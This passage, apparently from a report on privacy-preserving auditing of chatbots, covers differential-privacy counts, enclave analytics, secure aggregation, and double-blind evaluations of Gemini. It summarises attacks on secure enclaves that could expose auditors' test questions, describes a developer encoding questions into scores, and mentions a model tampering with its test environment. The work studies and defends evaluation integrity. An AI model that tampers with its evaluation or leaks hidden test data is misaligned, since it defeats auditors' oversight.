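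SHIP's accuracy on WildChat was higher with a privacy budget of 1 than with a budget of 10, so noise was probably not its main source of error. Auditors can also ask some follow-up questions without using more of the privacy budget, since querying the table is post-processing, but only about attributes that someone chose at the start. SHIP did badly on the order of topics in a conversation and missed most of the longer sequences. That would be a problem for an auditor checking whether a chatbot moves from flattery to endorsing a delusion.

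DP-SPIN, the system in Razeghi's paper, measures a list of concepts fixed in advance instead of discovering topics. Each record contributes a total weight of at most one, divided among up to three concepts. The system adds up the weights for each concept, adds noise, and gives the ten concepts with the largest totals to a language model to describe. A separate program checks that the description matches the noisy totals, but it cannot check whether those totals describe the records correctly. Because the list stays the same, an auditor can compare one month or model version with another, which is difficult when each analysis creates its own clusters.

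DP-SPIN can also protect users by scaling down each person's total weight to a fixed maximum. With that maximum set at one, the ten concepts it selected from Amazon and Yelp reviews had nearly as much total weight as the true top ten. Nobody has shown that it works as well on chatbot conversations, which are longer and more varied. When Razeghi inserted a small number of records about a test concept, that concept rarely appeared in the published ten.

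Summaries of the consumer complaints scored an average of 4.67 out of 5 for faithfulness with DP-SPIN and 5 with a plain noisy count of fixed categories. The comparison used only three summaries of each kind, and the judge compared each summary with the released figures, not the original complaints. Still, an auditor with a specific question probably doesn't need anything more elaborate than a noisy count.

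### Comparing groups of people

Suppose that 20 of the 100 cases come from 100,000 conversations with teenagers and the other 80 from 900,000 with adults. The rate is more than twice as high for teenagers. With conversation-level protection and a budget of 1, each count has noise of about ±3, so the difference is still clear, but user-level noise of ±150 would hide it. Counts for small groups can be unreliable even with conversation-level protection. If a minority language accounts for 5,000 conversations and three of the cases, the published count could easily be zero or six, even though the rate for that group is six times the average.

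Comparisons of this kind also depend on knowing which group people belong to, and developers often do not know. Meta has dealt with both problems in a system that it runs on housing advertisements under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. The government had alleged that the company's advertising system discriminated. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the measurement works. Meta takes gender from what users report, and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. For each advertisement, it compares the share of views that went to group $g$, written $d_g$, with the share $e_g$ expected from the eligible audience:

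$$V = \frac{1}{2} \sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

If men and women should each get half the views but men get 40%, $V$ is 10%. The settlement requires $V$ to be no more than 10% by gender for 91.7% of advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and no more than 10% by estimated race for 81.0% of them. Meta adds noise to the measurements and sends aggregate figures every four months to an outside reviewer, which recalculates $V$ and checks whether Meta has met the targets. Imana and colleagues object that the reviewer cannot see Meta's internal data or run test advertisements, and that the noise makes the figures less accurate and harder to verify.

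Noise can bias $V$ upwards because taking absolute values makes errors in either direction count as imbalance. Suppose an advertisement has exactly 300 views, half of them by men, and the count of men has Laplace noise with a scale of 10. On average, this balanced advertisement would appear to be about 3 percentage points out of balance. A reviewer can allow for this if they know the scale of the noise, but otherwise they may blame the advertising system for it.

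The choice of measure can hide more than the noise does. Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction reduced $V$, but the corrected advertisements reached fewer different people for the same money. The reviewer would not notice this because it receives no cost data.

### Whether noise lets a developer hide harm

Adding noise to its figures mostly doesn't help a company hide something if the size of the noise is known. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's system for measuring racial fairness, which deliberately falsifies some of its data. About 6% of the company's US members have reported their race or ethnicity in a survey with six categories. Before using an answer, the system either keeps it, with probability $\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+5}$,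 or replaces it with one of the other five categories at random.

With $\varepsilon = 1$, for illustration, a true answer survives 35.2% of the time, and each wrong answer replaces it 13.0% of the time. If the true share of a group is $p$, the share in the altered data is on average

$$q = 0.352p + 0.130(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - 0.130}{0.222}.$$

A group that makes up 20% of respondents would appear as about 17.4%, and the formula corrects this to 20%. With 10,000 respondents, the error range would be wider, at about ±3.3 percentage points instead of ±0.8. Nobody can tell which answers are false, but the estimate for the group is unbiased.

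Laplace noise is even easier to allow for because it averages zero. If a developer published 50 separate counts of about 100 cases each, with noise of ±3 on each, the total of about 5,000 would have noise of only about ±20. Noise of ±3 also cannot hide a large change, such as a count doubling from 100 to 200.

The developer can still hide harm through its choice of settings. To distinguish $c$ cases from none, an auditor needs a privacy budget of roughly $\varepsilon \ge 3\Delta/c$. For 100 cases and up to 50 conversations per user, the budget must be at least 1.5. An auditor can do this calculation before agreeing to the terms to check whether the answer can be useful. The developer should disclose the budget, the value of $\delta$, the cap on contributions, the type of noise, and whether the guarantee protects conversations or users. Auditors can judge such claims with the *Guidelines for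 Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, the US standards agency.

An auditor can't recover a category that the developer has left out of the published counts. If the developer publishes only clusters with a noisy size above 500, a category with 100 cases disappears. The auditor can infer from its absence that it had no more than about 500 cases, but only if they know that the category was on the developer's list. Thirty kinds of harm with 100 cases each could all be left out this way, for a total of 3,000 missing cases.

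When the list of categories is fixed, the developer has no privacy reason to leave any out. DP-SPIN's simpler versions add noise to every concept before picking the top ten, so publishing the rest would use no more of the privacy budget. The auditor should ask for the whole table, including negative counts. Replacing negative counts with zero biases totals upwards. With a noise scale of 1, it would make a thousand empty categories add up to about 500 cases that never happened.

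## Measuring behaviour when even the developer cannot read the conversations

Adding noise to a count requires somebody who has the conversations and can count them. Some AI services now keep no record that their own developer can read. When a chatbot on such a service encourages a delusion, the case can be counted only if software classified the conversation while the text still existed.

### What the services keep

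When a model runs on the user's phone, the conversation can stay there. Phones can run only fairly small models, so Apple, Google and Meta send harder requests to secure enclaves in data centres, where the hardware is meant to stop even their staff from reading the requests.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system, introduced in 2024, whose servers delete each request after replying. They have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell for engineers, even during an outage. In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres under the same requirements, although Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system, which discards a user's data at the end of the session and by default lets nothing out.

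Meta's version handles AI requests in WhatsApp, including Incognito Chat, a chatbot mode Meta announced in May 2026. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) lists what may leave the enclave. Some models inside the enclave classify what users send, but Meta designed the system so that its staff cannot infer the results, even from the volume of traffic.

Anthropic instead offers some business customers a contract under which its servers process their requests as usual, but it agrees not to store the text except to comply with the law or combat misuse. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which an auditor could count. But the classifiers are meant to enforce Anthropic's usage policy, so they may not flag a conversation in which Claude endorsed a delusion. Once the text is gone, nobody can check the results against it.

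| Service | What the developer can keep | What it cannot keep |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Logs and metrics that it specified and audited in advance | Requests and replies |
| Meta Private Processing | Approved log messages, redacted error reports, numerical counters, and any web searches the model makes (up to 100 characters each) | Messages, replies and classifier results |
| Google Private AI Compute | Anonymous statistics, such as counts with differential privacy | Requests and replies after the session |
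| Anthropic, with zero data retention | Safety classifier results, and text it needs for legal or misuse reasons | All other text, under the contract |

In 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring zero-retention customers to turn retention on before using its Mythos-class models. It made the change after businesses objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Monitoring data can now stay in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer decides who reviews flagged activity. An auditor would therefore have to approach each customer separately.

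Outsiders have examined some of the enclave systems, mainly to find out whether users' messages could leak. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one such audit. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs that run in its enclaves but keeps the models and their system prompts private. A researcher could therefore be confident that Meta cannot read a conversation but still not know what instructions the chatbot had.

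### Counting inside an enclave

Google has shown that a developer can still get counts from text it cannot read. Its Recorder app, on Pixel phones, transcribes and summarises recordings, and the company wanted to know what people record. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how the system works:

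1. If the user has opted in, the phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that names the programs allowed to process it.
2. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the key service's code and the policy are in a public log.
3. Inside the enclave, a small model called Gemma 3 4B reads one transcript at a time and assigns it a category, such as "reminder" or "business meeting". The software resets the model after each transcript.
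4. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the categories and adds noise.
5. Google receives the noisy counts.

The same method could measure an AI system's behaviour. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest having a model in the enclave grade the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. For a chatbot, the model could check whether the assistant had affirmed a false belief.

Lagzdin and Ramage give the privacy budget as 1 per user. But Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload separately, so protecting a user depends on controlling how often their phone uploads.

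The system is still small by chatbot standards. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that it runs only on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. If a chatbot encouraged a delusion in one conversation in 10,000, a batch would contain about ten cases, with noise of about ±3 at a privacy budget of 1. Models with more than 20 billion parameters are still difficult to run this way, and a small model may be poor at judging whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion in a long conversation.

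An auditor should also ask for the exact prompt. Cheu and colleagues left the prompt out of the policy that phones check, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever question the model answers. Google's analysts can therefore change the prompt freely, but an auditor cannot tell from the public record whether a developer used the agreed definition of "encouraging a delusion" or a laxer one. For an audit, the policy would also have to fix the prompt and the model.

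### Adding up answers that no server can read

An enclave still decrypts the text, so users have to trust the hardware. Gascón and Raykova (2026) point out in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly find new ways to get information out of enclaves. Secure aggregation avoids this problem when the developer needs only a sum. Each phone classifies its own conversation, then sends a disguised number that reveals nothing until the server adds it to everyone else's.

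Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each use a chatbot. Each phone holds a 1 if the chatbot endorsed a delusion and a 0 if it did not. Ana's phone holds a 1, Ben's a 0 and Cleo's a 1. Each pair of phones privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. Ana and Ben share 37, Ana and Cleo share 52, and Ben and Cleo share 81. One phone in each pair adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps round at 100, so 101 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 99.

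$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Ana sends} \quad & 1 + 37 + 52 = 90 \\
\text{Ben sends} \quad & 0 - 37 + 81 = 44 \\
\text{Cleo sends} \quad & 1 - 52 - 81 = -132 \rightarrow 68 \\
\text{Total} \quad & 90 + 44 + 68 = 202 \rightarrow 2
\end{aligned}
$$

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server gets the correct total, 2. The number 90 reveals nothing about Ana's answer, because the masks are random and her phone was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, whichever answer it held.

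The total can still reveal individual answers. If it had been 3, the server would have known all three answers. If Ben and Cleo gave their masks to the server, it could work out Ana's answer. Large groups reduce both risks, and adding noise protects against the first.

Phones that drop out cause a more practical problem. If Ben's phone loses its connection, the masks he shared no longer cancel, and the server receives 90 + 68 = 158, which wraps round to 58. Older protocols deal with this in extra rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova say that Google was limited in how widely it could use these protocols because phones had to stay online through several rounds.

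In the new protocol, each phone sends a single encrypted message. The server adds the messages together without decrypting them, and small committees of phones hold information that can unlock only the noisy total. The server's part runs in an enclave as a second layer of protection. Google is using the protocol to study SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content, and hopes to measure how often the service's classifiers are right. That requires judging whether each alert was correct, as well as counting the alerts.

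Secure aggregation protects users better than an enclave alone, but it makes classification harder. The server can only add numbers, so the conversation has to be classified on the phone by a smaller model than a data centre could run.

### Noise on each phone or noise on the total

A third option is for each phone to add noise to its answer before sending it. Nobody then has to trust a server, an enclave or other people's phones, but the total is far less accurate.

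For a yes-or-no question, each phone can randomise its answer much as LinkedIn's system randomises survey answers. It sends the true answer with probability $\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$ and the opposite answer otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it tells the truth 73.1% of the time. A similar correction makes the estimated total right on average, but every phone contributes some error. If $n$ phones answer, the standard deviations of the noise are

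$$\text{on each phone: } \frac{\sqrt{n e^{\varepsilon}}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1} \approx 0.96\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{on the total: } \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} \approx 1.4.$$

With a million users, adding noise on each phone gives a standard deviation of about 960 and a 95% range of about ±1,900. For the same privacy budget, adding Laplace noise to the total gives a range of ±3, which is more than 600 times narrower.

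| Users affected, out of a million | Likely estimate with noise on the total | Likely estimate with noise on each phone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.01%) | 97 to 103 | −1,800 to 2,000 |
| 700 (0.07%) | 697 to 703 | −1,200 to 2,600 |
| 100,000 (10%) | 99,997 to 100,003 | 98,100 to 101,900 |

The middle row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each phone added noise, an auditor could not distinguish that group from zero users. Even a budget of 4, which protects users much less, would leave a range of ±270. More users would help, because the range grows only with the square root of the number of users. But with a budget of 1, the auditor would need about 350 million users for a group of one in 10,000 to be as large as the noise.

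Apple uses this approach to learn what people ask for in Genmoji, its tool for making custom emoji. Its servers check whether a particular fragment of a prompt has appeared on randomly chosen phones whose owners have opted in. Each phone sends back either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the amount of noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. This works well for popular requests like "dinosaur in a cowboy hat", but an auditor using the same method would miss a strange title that a chatbot had given to only 50 people.

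For longer texts such as emails, Apple sends phones embeddings of synthetic messages. Each phone compares them with a few of the user's recent emails and sends back a noisy report of which synthetic message is closest. An auditor could send synthetic examples of a chatbot endorsing delusions in the same way. But a phone picks the closest example even if none is similar, so the auditor could not count each pick as a case.

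Secure aggregation can recover most of the lost accuracy. As Cheu and colleagues explain, some systems have each phone add only a small share of the noise. With a million phones, nearly all the shares can be zero and still add noise of about ±3 to the total. Each share is too small to protect anyone alone, so this is safe only if the masks used in secure aggregation hide the individual answers.

### What nobody can go back and check

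Noisy counts can replace stored conversations when the auditor chose the question in advance, but they help little after an unexpected incident. Adler could analyse the conversation of more than a million words because its user still had it. Incognito Chat's messages disappear by default, including from the user's phone. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, told the BBC that this risked a lack of accountability for the AI's answers. According to the BBC report, which MyJoyOnline carried, the concern is that nobody could find evidence of whether someone's chats had led to their death.

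WhatsApp users can protect themselves to some extent by having the app produce a report of their requests, the replies and the software that handled them. But Meta leaves these reports off by default, and they omit messages that are no longer available, so people who did not expect to need one may have little to show an investigator.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes that an enclave sign a record linking the model version and its output to a hash of the input, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Bicakci designed this for funding agencies, but a chatbot's enclave could give users a similar receipt. An investigator could then check that a conversation was genuine without the company ever having stored it, but only if the user still had the text and shared it.

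The developer also cannot ask new questions about old conversations. When Google's phones upload a transcript, they specify what processing is allowed, including how many times the transcript may contribute to a result (once, in the example Cheu and colleagues give). The decryption keys also expire. Suppose an auditor learns in June that a chatbot was telling people in April to stop taking their medication. The developer could start counting such cases in June, but if it had replaced the model in May, the count would describe a different model.

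The auditor also cannot correct the classifier's mistakes by reading a sample of what it flagged. This is a serious problem when the behaviour is rare, because most flagged conversations may then be false alarms.

The developer could estimate the false-alarm rate by running a separate batch of human-labelled conversations through the same enclave. The rate on private conversations could still be different, as with labelled conversations from WildChat. When the classifier runs on the phone, the phone could also prompt the user to let a reviewer read a flagged conversation, but the users who agreed might not be typical.

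### Privacy from surveillance and harm that nobody counts

People have good reasons to want conversations that no company can read. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told the BBC that many users feel uncomfortable giving a company personal information about their health, relationships or finances, but still want answers. Once a company has a readable record, it can find other uses for it. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) notes that Meta decided to use people's ordinary AI chats to personalise advertising. Meta could not do this with Incognito chats if the enclave works as described. A promise not to look at the data also does not prevent theft or accidental copying. Apple notes that criminals try to steal administrators' credentials, and that engineers can copy private data by accident while fixing a fault.

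On the other hand, people may be most likely to choose a private mode for the conversations in which a chatbot could do the most harm. Cathcart said that Meta's chatbot would err on the side of caution in Incognito Chat and refuse requests that might be harmful. Auditors can test this with their own prompts, but those tests would not show how often the chatbot fails with real users.

Private modes can also distort the figures for ordinary chats. Suppose a chatbot encourages a delusion in 100 of a million conversations. The developer then introduces a private mode, and half of those 100 conversations move there, along with 5% of the others. The developer can now find 50 cases in about 950,000 readable conversations. The measured rate has fallen by 47%, although the chatbot behaves as before.

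Developers can count behaviours without surveilling users, because a noisy total from a large group reveals very little about any one person. Meta already runs classifiers inside its enclaves, so it could probably publish such totals without letting its staff read the conversations. Investigating a particular death is harder to reconcile with privacy, because someone has to keep the text. Letting users keep it, with a receipt proving it is genuine, seems better than restoring a central record of everyone's conversations. In the meantime, developers could publish how many conversations happen in private modes, so that auditors at least know how much traffic their figures leave out.

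## Testing confidential weights with confidential questions in a secure enclave

The enclaves that hide users' messages from a developer can also run the developer's private model on an auditor's private questions. This kind of test, called a double-blind evaluation, hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google and four partners had run this kind of test on a Gemini model.

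If the delusion auditor sends its 200 test conversations through the developer's ordinary interface, it has to trust the developer's promise not to log them. Isaac and colleagues say that such promises, backed by contracts, have long kept outsiders' test questions confidential. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that a promise can still be broken by accident if a stored copy of the questions ends up in training data.

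They cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models. These studies show that leaked questions spoil a test, but they are weaker evidence that auditors' questions leak, because Xu and colleagues studied tests that were already public, which a developer can pick up from the web without an auditor's involvement.

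### How an enclave protects memory

The protection starts with a secret number that the manufacturer burns into each processor. The chip derives a private signing key from this number, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave puts in main memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. The machine's owner can look at the memory but should see only encrypted data.

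Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. The 2026 trial with Gemini paired an Intel processor, which supports enclaves through a technology called TDX, with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The two chips encrypt the data that passes between them, but as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out, the H100 does not encrypt its memory. While the model was running, the weights and questions in that memory were unencrypted, and their protection depended on the GPU blocking access.

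The H100 also leaves its fast direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, so a protected model split across several H100s has to send traffic between them through the main processor. This did not affect the trial, because the model fitted on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for its weights alone. Nvidia's next generation of GPUs encrypts the direct links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

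### How attestation works

Encrypted memory does not protect the data if the software inside the enclave leaks it. An administrator who could log in remotely, for example, could change the program or copy the questions. Before sending anything secret, each side therefore needs to know exactly what software the enclave is running. It learns this through attestation, which Trask and colleagues describe as follows.

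As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. In simplified form, if $L_i$ is the $i$-th layer, $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ means "joined to", the running measurement is

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\Vert\, L_i).$$

Here $L_1$ might be the firmware, $L_2$ the operating system and $L_3$ the program that runs the test. If someone changes one line of the operating system, $m_2$ changes and so does every measurement after it.

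The chip then signs a report containing the measurements, a random number the auditor sent beforehand, and a public key the enclave created when it started. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The auditor encrypts its questions with the public key, so only the enclave it has just checked can read them.

A hash alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed software. To identify that software, the auditor needs its source code and a reproducible build, which turns the code into the same file, bit for bit, every time. The auditor can then compute the expected hash or rely on others who have done so. One honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. If any measurement differs from the expected value, the auditor sends nothing.

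If a developer secretly adds a line that copies every question to a file it can read later, the hash changes and the auditor notices. But if that line was in the published source code all along and nobody spotted it, every hash matches. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclave technology, likewise notes that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, not whether the code is correct.

Some layers still have to be trusted. The lowest-level firmware is closed-source, so nobody outside the chipmaker can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, so the operator cannot use it to target one auditor.

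They also speculate that attestation could help with tests of very capable models. They suggest that if a model tampered with its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt immediately. That would need continuous checking, because an ordinary measurement describes the software only as it was at launch.

### From mock model to released result

Attestation lets two parties who do not trust each other share a computer, provided both can read the program it will run. A double-blind evaluation is harder because each side may also want to hide some of its code. The procedure that Trask and colleagues propose uses PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, and has six steps:

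1. The developer can provide a mock model that accepts the same inputs as the real one, and the auditor can provide mock questions. Each side uses the other's mock to write and test its code.
2. One side rents an enclave and starts it. That side can switch it off, but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides request the signed measurements and check them.
4. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads its questions and scoring code. Either side may black out parts of its code.
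5. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The developer's blacked-out code is the weak point because it could send the questions out of the enclave. Even a secret program consists of basic operations that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. The proposed solution is to use a tool to check that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. The auditor then knows that the hidden code cannot contact the outside world, without learning what it computes.

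Hidden code can still affect the result, so a dishonest developer could make its model answer in a pattern that encodes part of a question, then read the pattern in the scores. A single score rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits, or about one character of text. Separate pass-or-fail results for 200 questions could carry 200 bits, or about 25 characters. The auditor can largely prevent this leak by withholding detailed results from the developer.

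### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, so neither used anything secret. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions.

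Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The participants spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the computers and the rest, about 96%, making decisions. Beers and Toner give a less precise figure of under two hours for running the evaluation. Neither figure is much help in estimating how long a real audit would take, because lawyers and security staff would have to approve the release of valuable secrets before any such call.

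The 2024 pilot also revealed more than a real test would. The outside researchers could see the model's design, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Participants said the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the padlock that browsers display for a secure website.

### The 2026 trials

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two trials in 2026 that used real secrets. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first with questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) then ran the second with its own private questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's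 context.

The MLCommons questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the replies, which its own staff judged. It therefore had the full transcripts, although the paper's diagram of the method shows only aggregate results leaving the enclave.

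| | 2024 pilot | 2026 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, private weights |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased AILuminate questions; Singapore AISI's private questions |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Whose services checked the attestation | Microsoft's and Nvidia's | Google's |
| Code | Model design and evaluation code visible to the other side | Some of Google's code neither open to inspection nor restricted to approved operations |
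| Published scores | None | None |

The technical report, Google's announcement and OpenMined's account all omit Gemini's scores and even the number of questions. The trials are therefore evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets, but provide no public evidence about how safe the model is. Google could also have run the model on AILuminate questions already in circulation. If the model had done noticeably better on those than on the reserve set, that would have suggested that leakage was affecting scores and that the extra secrecy was worthwhile.

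Trask and colleagues say the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work. They cite a 2023 article by Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, and report no measurement of their own. The account of the 2024 pilot also cites an outside source for the same figure. *Confidential LLM Inference* attributes most of the overhead to encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU and to delays in starting each task on the GPU, so the overhead will depend on the test. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

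### Gaps in the 2026 protection

Google's code for running Gemini contains proprietary operations that are not in any open-source library. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering for the project, so the partners could not inspect all the code or restrict all of it to approved operations. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it. The gap is serious because the uninspected code handled the questions. The model server communicated through connections inside the machine, which gave the code fewer ways to send data out, but AVERI could not confirm that it had no way to do so.

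AVERI also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare hashes. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. An auditor who sees the expected hash still has to trust Google that the build was made from the published code.

Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google, but the problem looks larger in light of their general argument for enclaves, which is that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not collude against the user. In these trials the cloud provider was also the developer, from whom the auditors wanted to hide their questions. If AVERI relied on Google's verification, a dishonest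 Google could in principle have approved altered software without any help from Intel.

There is no sign that Google did anything of the kind. Its security staff would have had to deceive partners who were examining the system closely, and would have gained only a few benchmark questions. The trials probably gave good protection against an accidental leak, which was the main worry, but they did not guarantee AVERI protection against a developer determined to cheat. To get closer to that guarantee, an auditor should itself check the chipmaker's signature and insist on software that it can rebuild.

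### Attacks on the chips

Even with perfect software, an enclave's security depends on the chip not leaking secret data. Researchers published several attacks in 2025 and 2026 that undermine this assumption.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access to a server with the older DDR4 memory | Secrecy of memory in Intel's SGX enclaves; AMD's attestation |
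| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Secrecy and attestation on Intel; secrecy of signing keys on AMD |
| TDXRay (2026) | Control of the host's software | Secrecy of users' prompts in Intel TDX enclaves |
| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the host's software and firmware | Attestation on AMD's first SEV-SNP chips |

Battering RAM and TEE.fail both place a small device between the memory and the motherboard. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, its device costs less than €50. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

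*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the same weakness. When the chip writes the same data to the same address twice, it encrypts the data identically both times. Someone watching the memory cannot read it directly, but can notice repetitions and gradually work out what some of them mean. The encryption in Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers did not repeat in this way. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

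TEE.fail is especially damaging for a double-blind evaluation because it exposes the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false reports. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran programs without protection while appearing to pass every check. A developer who did this could read all 200 of the auditor's conversations while the auditor saw the expected hashes.

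The chipmakers do not dispute these results, but say their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's enclaves still do not protect against physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix, for the same reason, and AMD gave the same answer to the Battering RAM researchers. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not repair the encryption on existing processors with an update.

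This is a reasonable position for a customer who rents a server from a well-run cloud company and mainly fears hackers. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. But according to the account of the 2024 pilot, neither side needed to trust the cloud provider. Since TEE.fail, that is no longer true if the provider has physical access to the machine.

Attestation does not show where a machine is or who can open it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes matching the chip's report with a separate one signed by the cloud provider, so that a user can confirm the enclave is in a real data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which users accept only specific processors known to be in secure places.

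Neither measure helps much if the developer owns the data centre. An auditor testing Gemini needs to hide its questions from Google, so proof that the model was running in a Google building would only reassure it about outsiders. A data centre owned by another company would protect the questions better, but the developer would then have to trust that company with its weights, as Anthropic would have had to trust Microsoft in 2024 if the model had been secret.

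### Attacks that need only software

Software attacks are more worrying for routine audits than physical tampering, which leaves evidence and takes some boldness. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed with TDXRay that whoever controls the host machine can recover prompts from an Intel TDX enclave, the type AVERI used, without touching the hardware.

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program on the main processor breaks the text into short pieces and looks up each piece in a large table. The host cannot read the enclave's memory, but it can detect which parts of memory the enclave is using. Different words lead to different parts of the table, so the host can work out the text from the pattern of memory use. Encryption on the GPU doesn't prevent this because the lookup happens before the text gets there.

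Hornetz and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two open models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and found that all three Intel processors they tested were vulnerable. They also built a defence, a lookup program that uses memory in the same way whatever the text, and found the slowdown acceptable for Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 pieces. Some of the researchers work at Google, and the team notified Google and other companies in November 2025, nine months before Google announced the double-blind trials. Trask and colleagues do not mention the attack or any defence against it. An auditor planning a similar test should ask whether the developer has defended against it, because the developer can apply the fix in software without waiting for new chips.

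Intel does not count this kind of indirect leak as a failure of TDX either. AMD's *TDXRay* says that the work reveals no new vulnerabilities in AMD products and that the company's enclaves are not meant to stop these techniques.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted a root secret from Milan processors, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. The keys that sign the processors' reports are derived from that secret, so an attacker who has it can forge a valid report for any firmware version. An auditor therefore gains nothing by insisting on the latest firmware. This contradicts Trask and colleagues, who write that a machine cannot misreport its firmware version because the version helps determine the signing key. AMD acknowledged the flaw that let Shen and Qin run their own code on the chip's security processor and published a notice about it in May 2026. The 2026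 double-blind trials used Intel processors, so this attack would not have worked against them.

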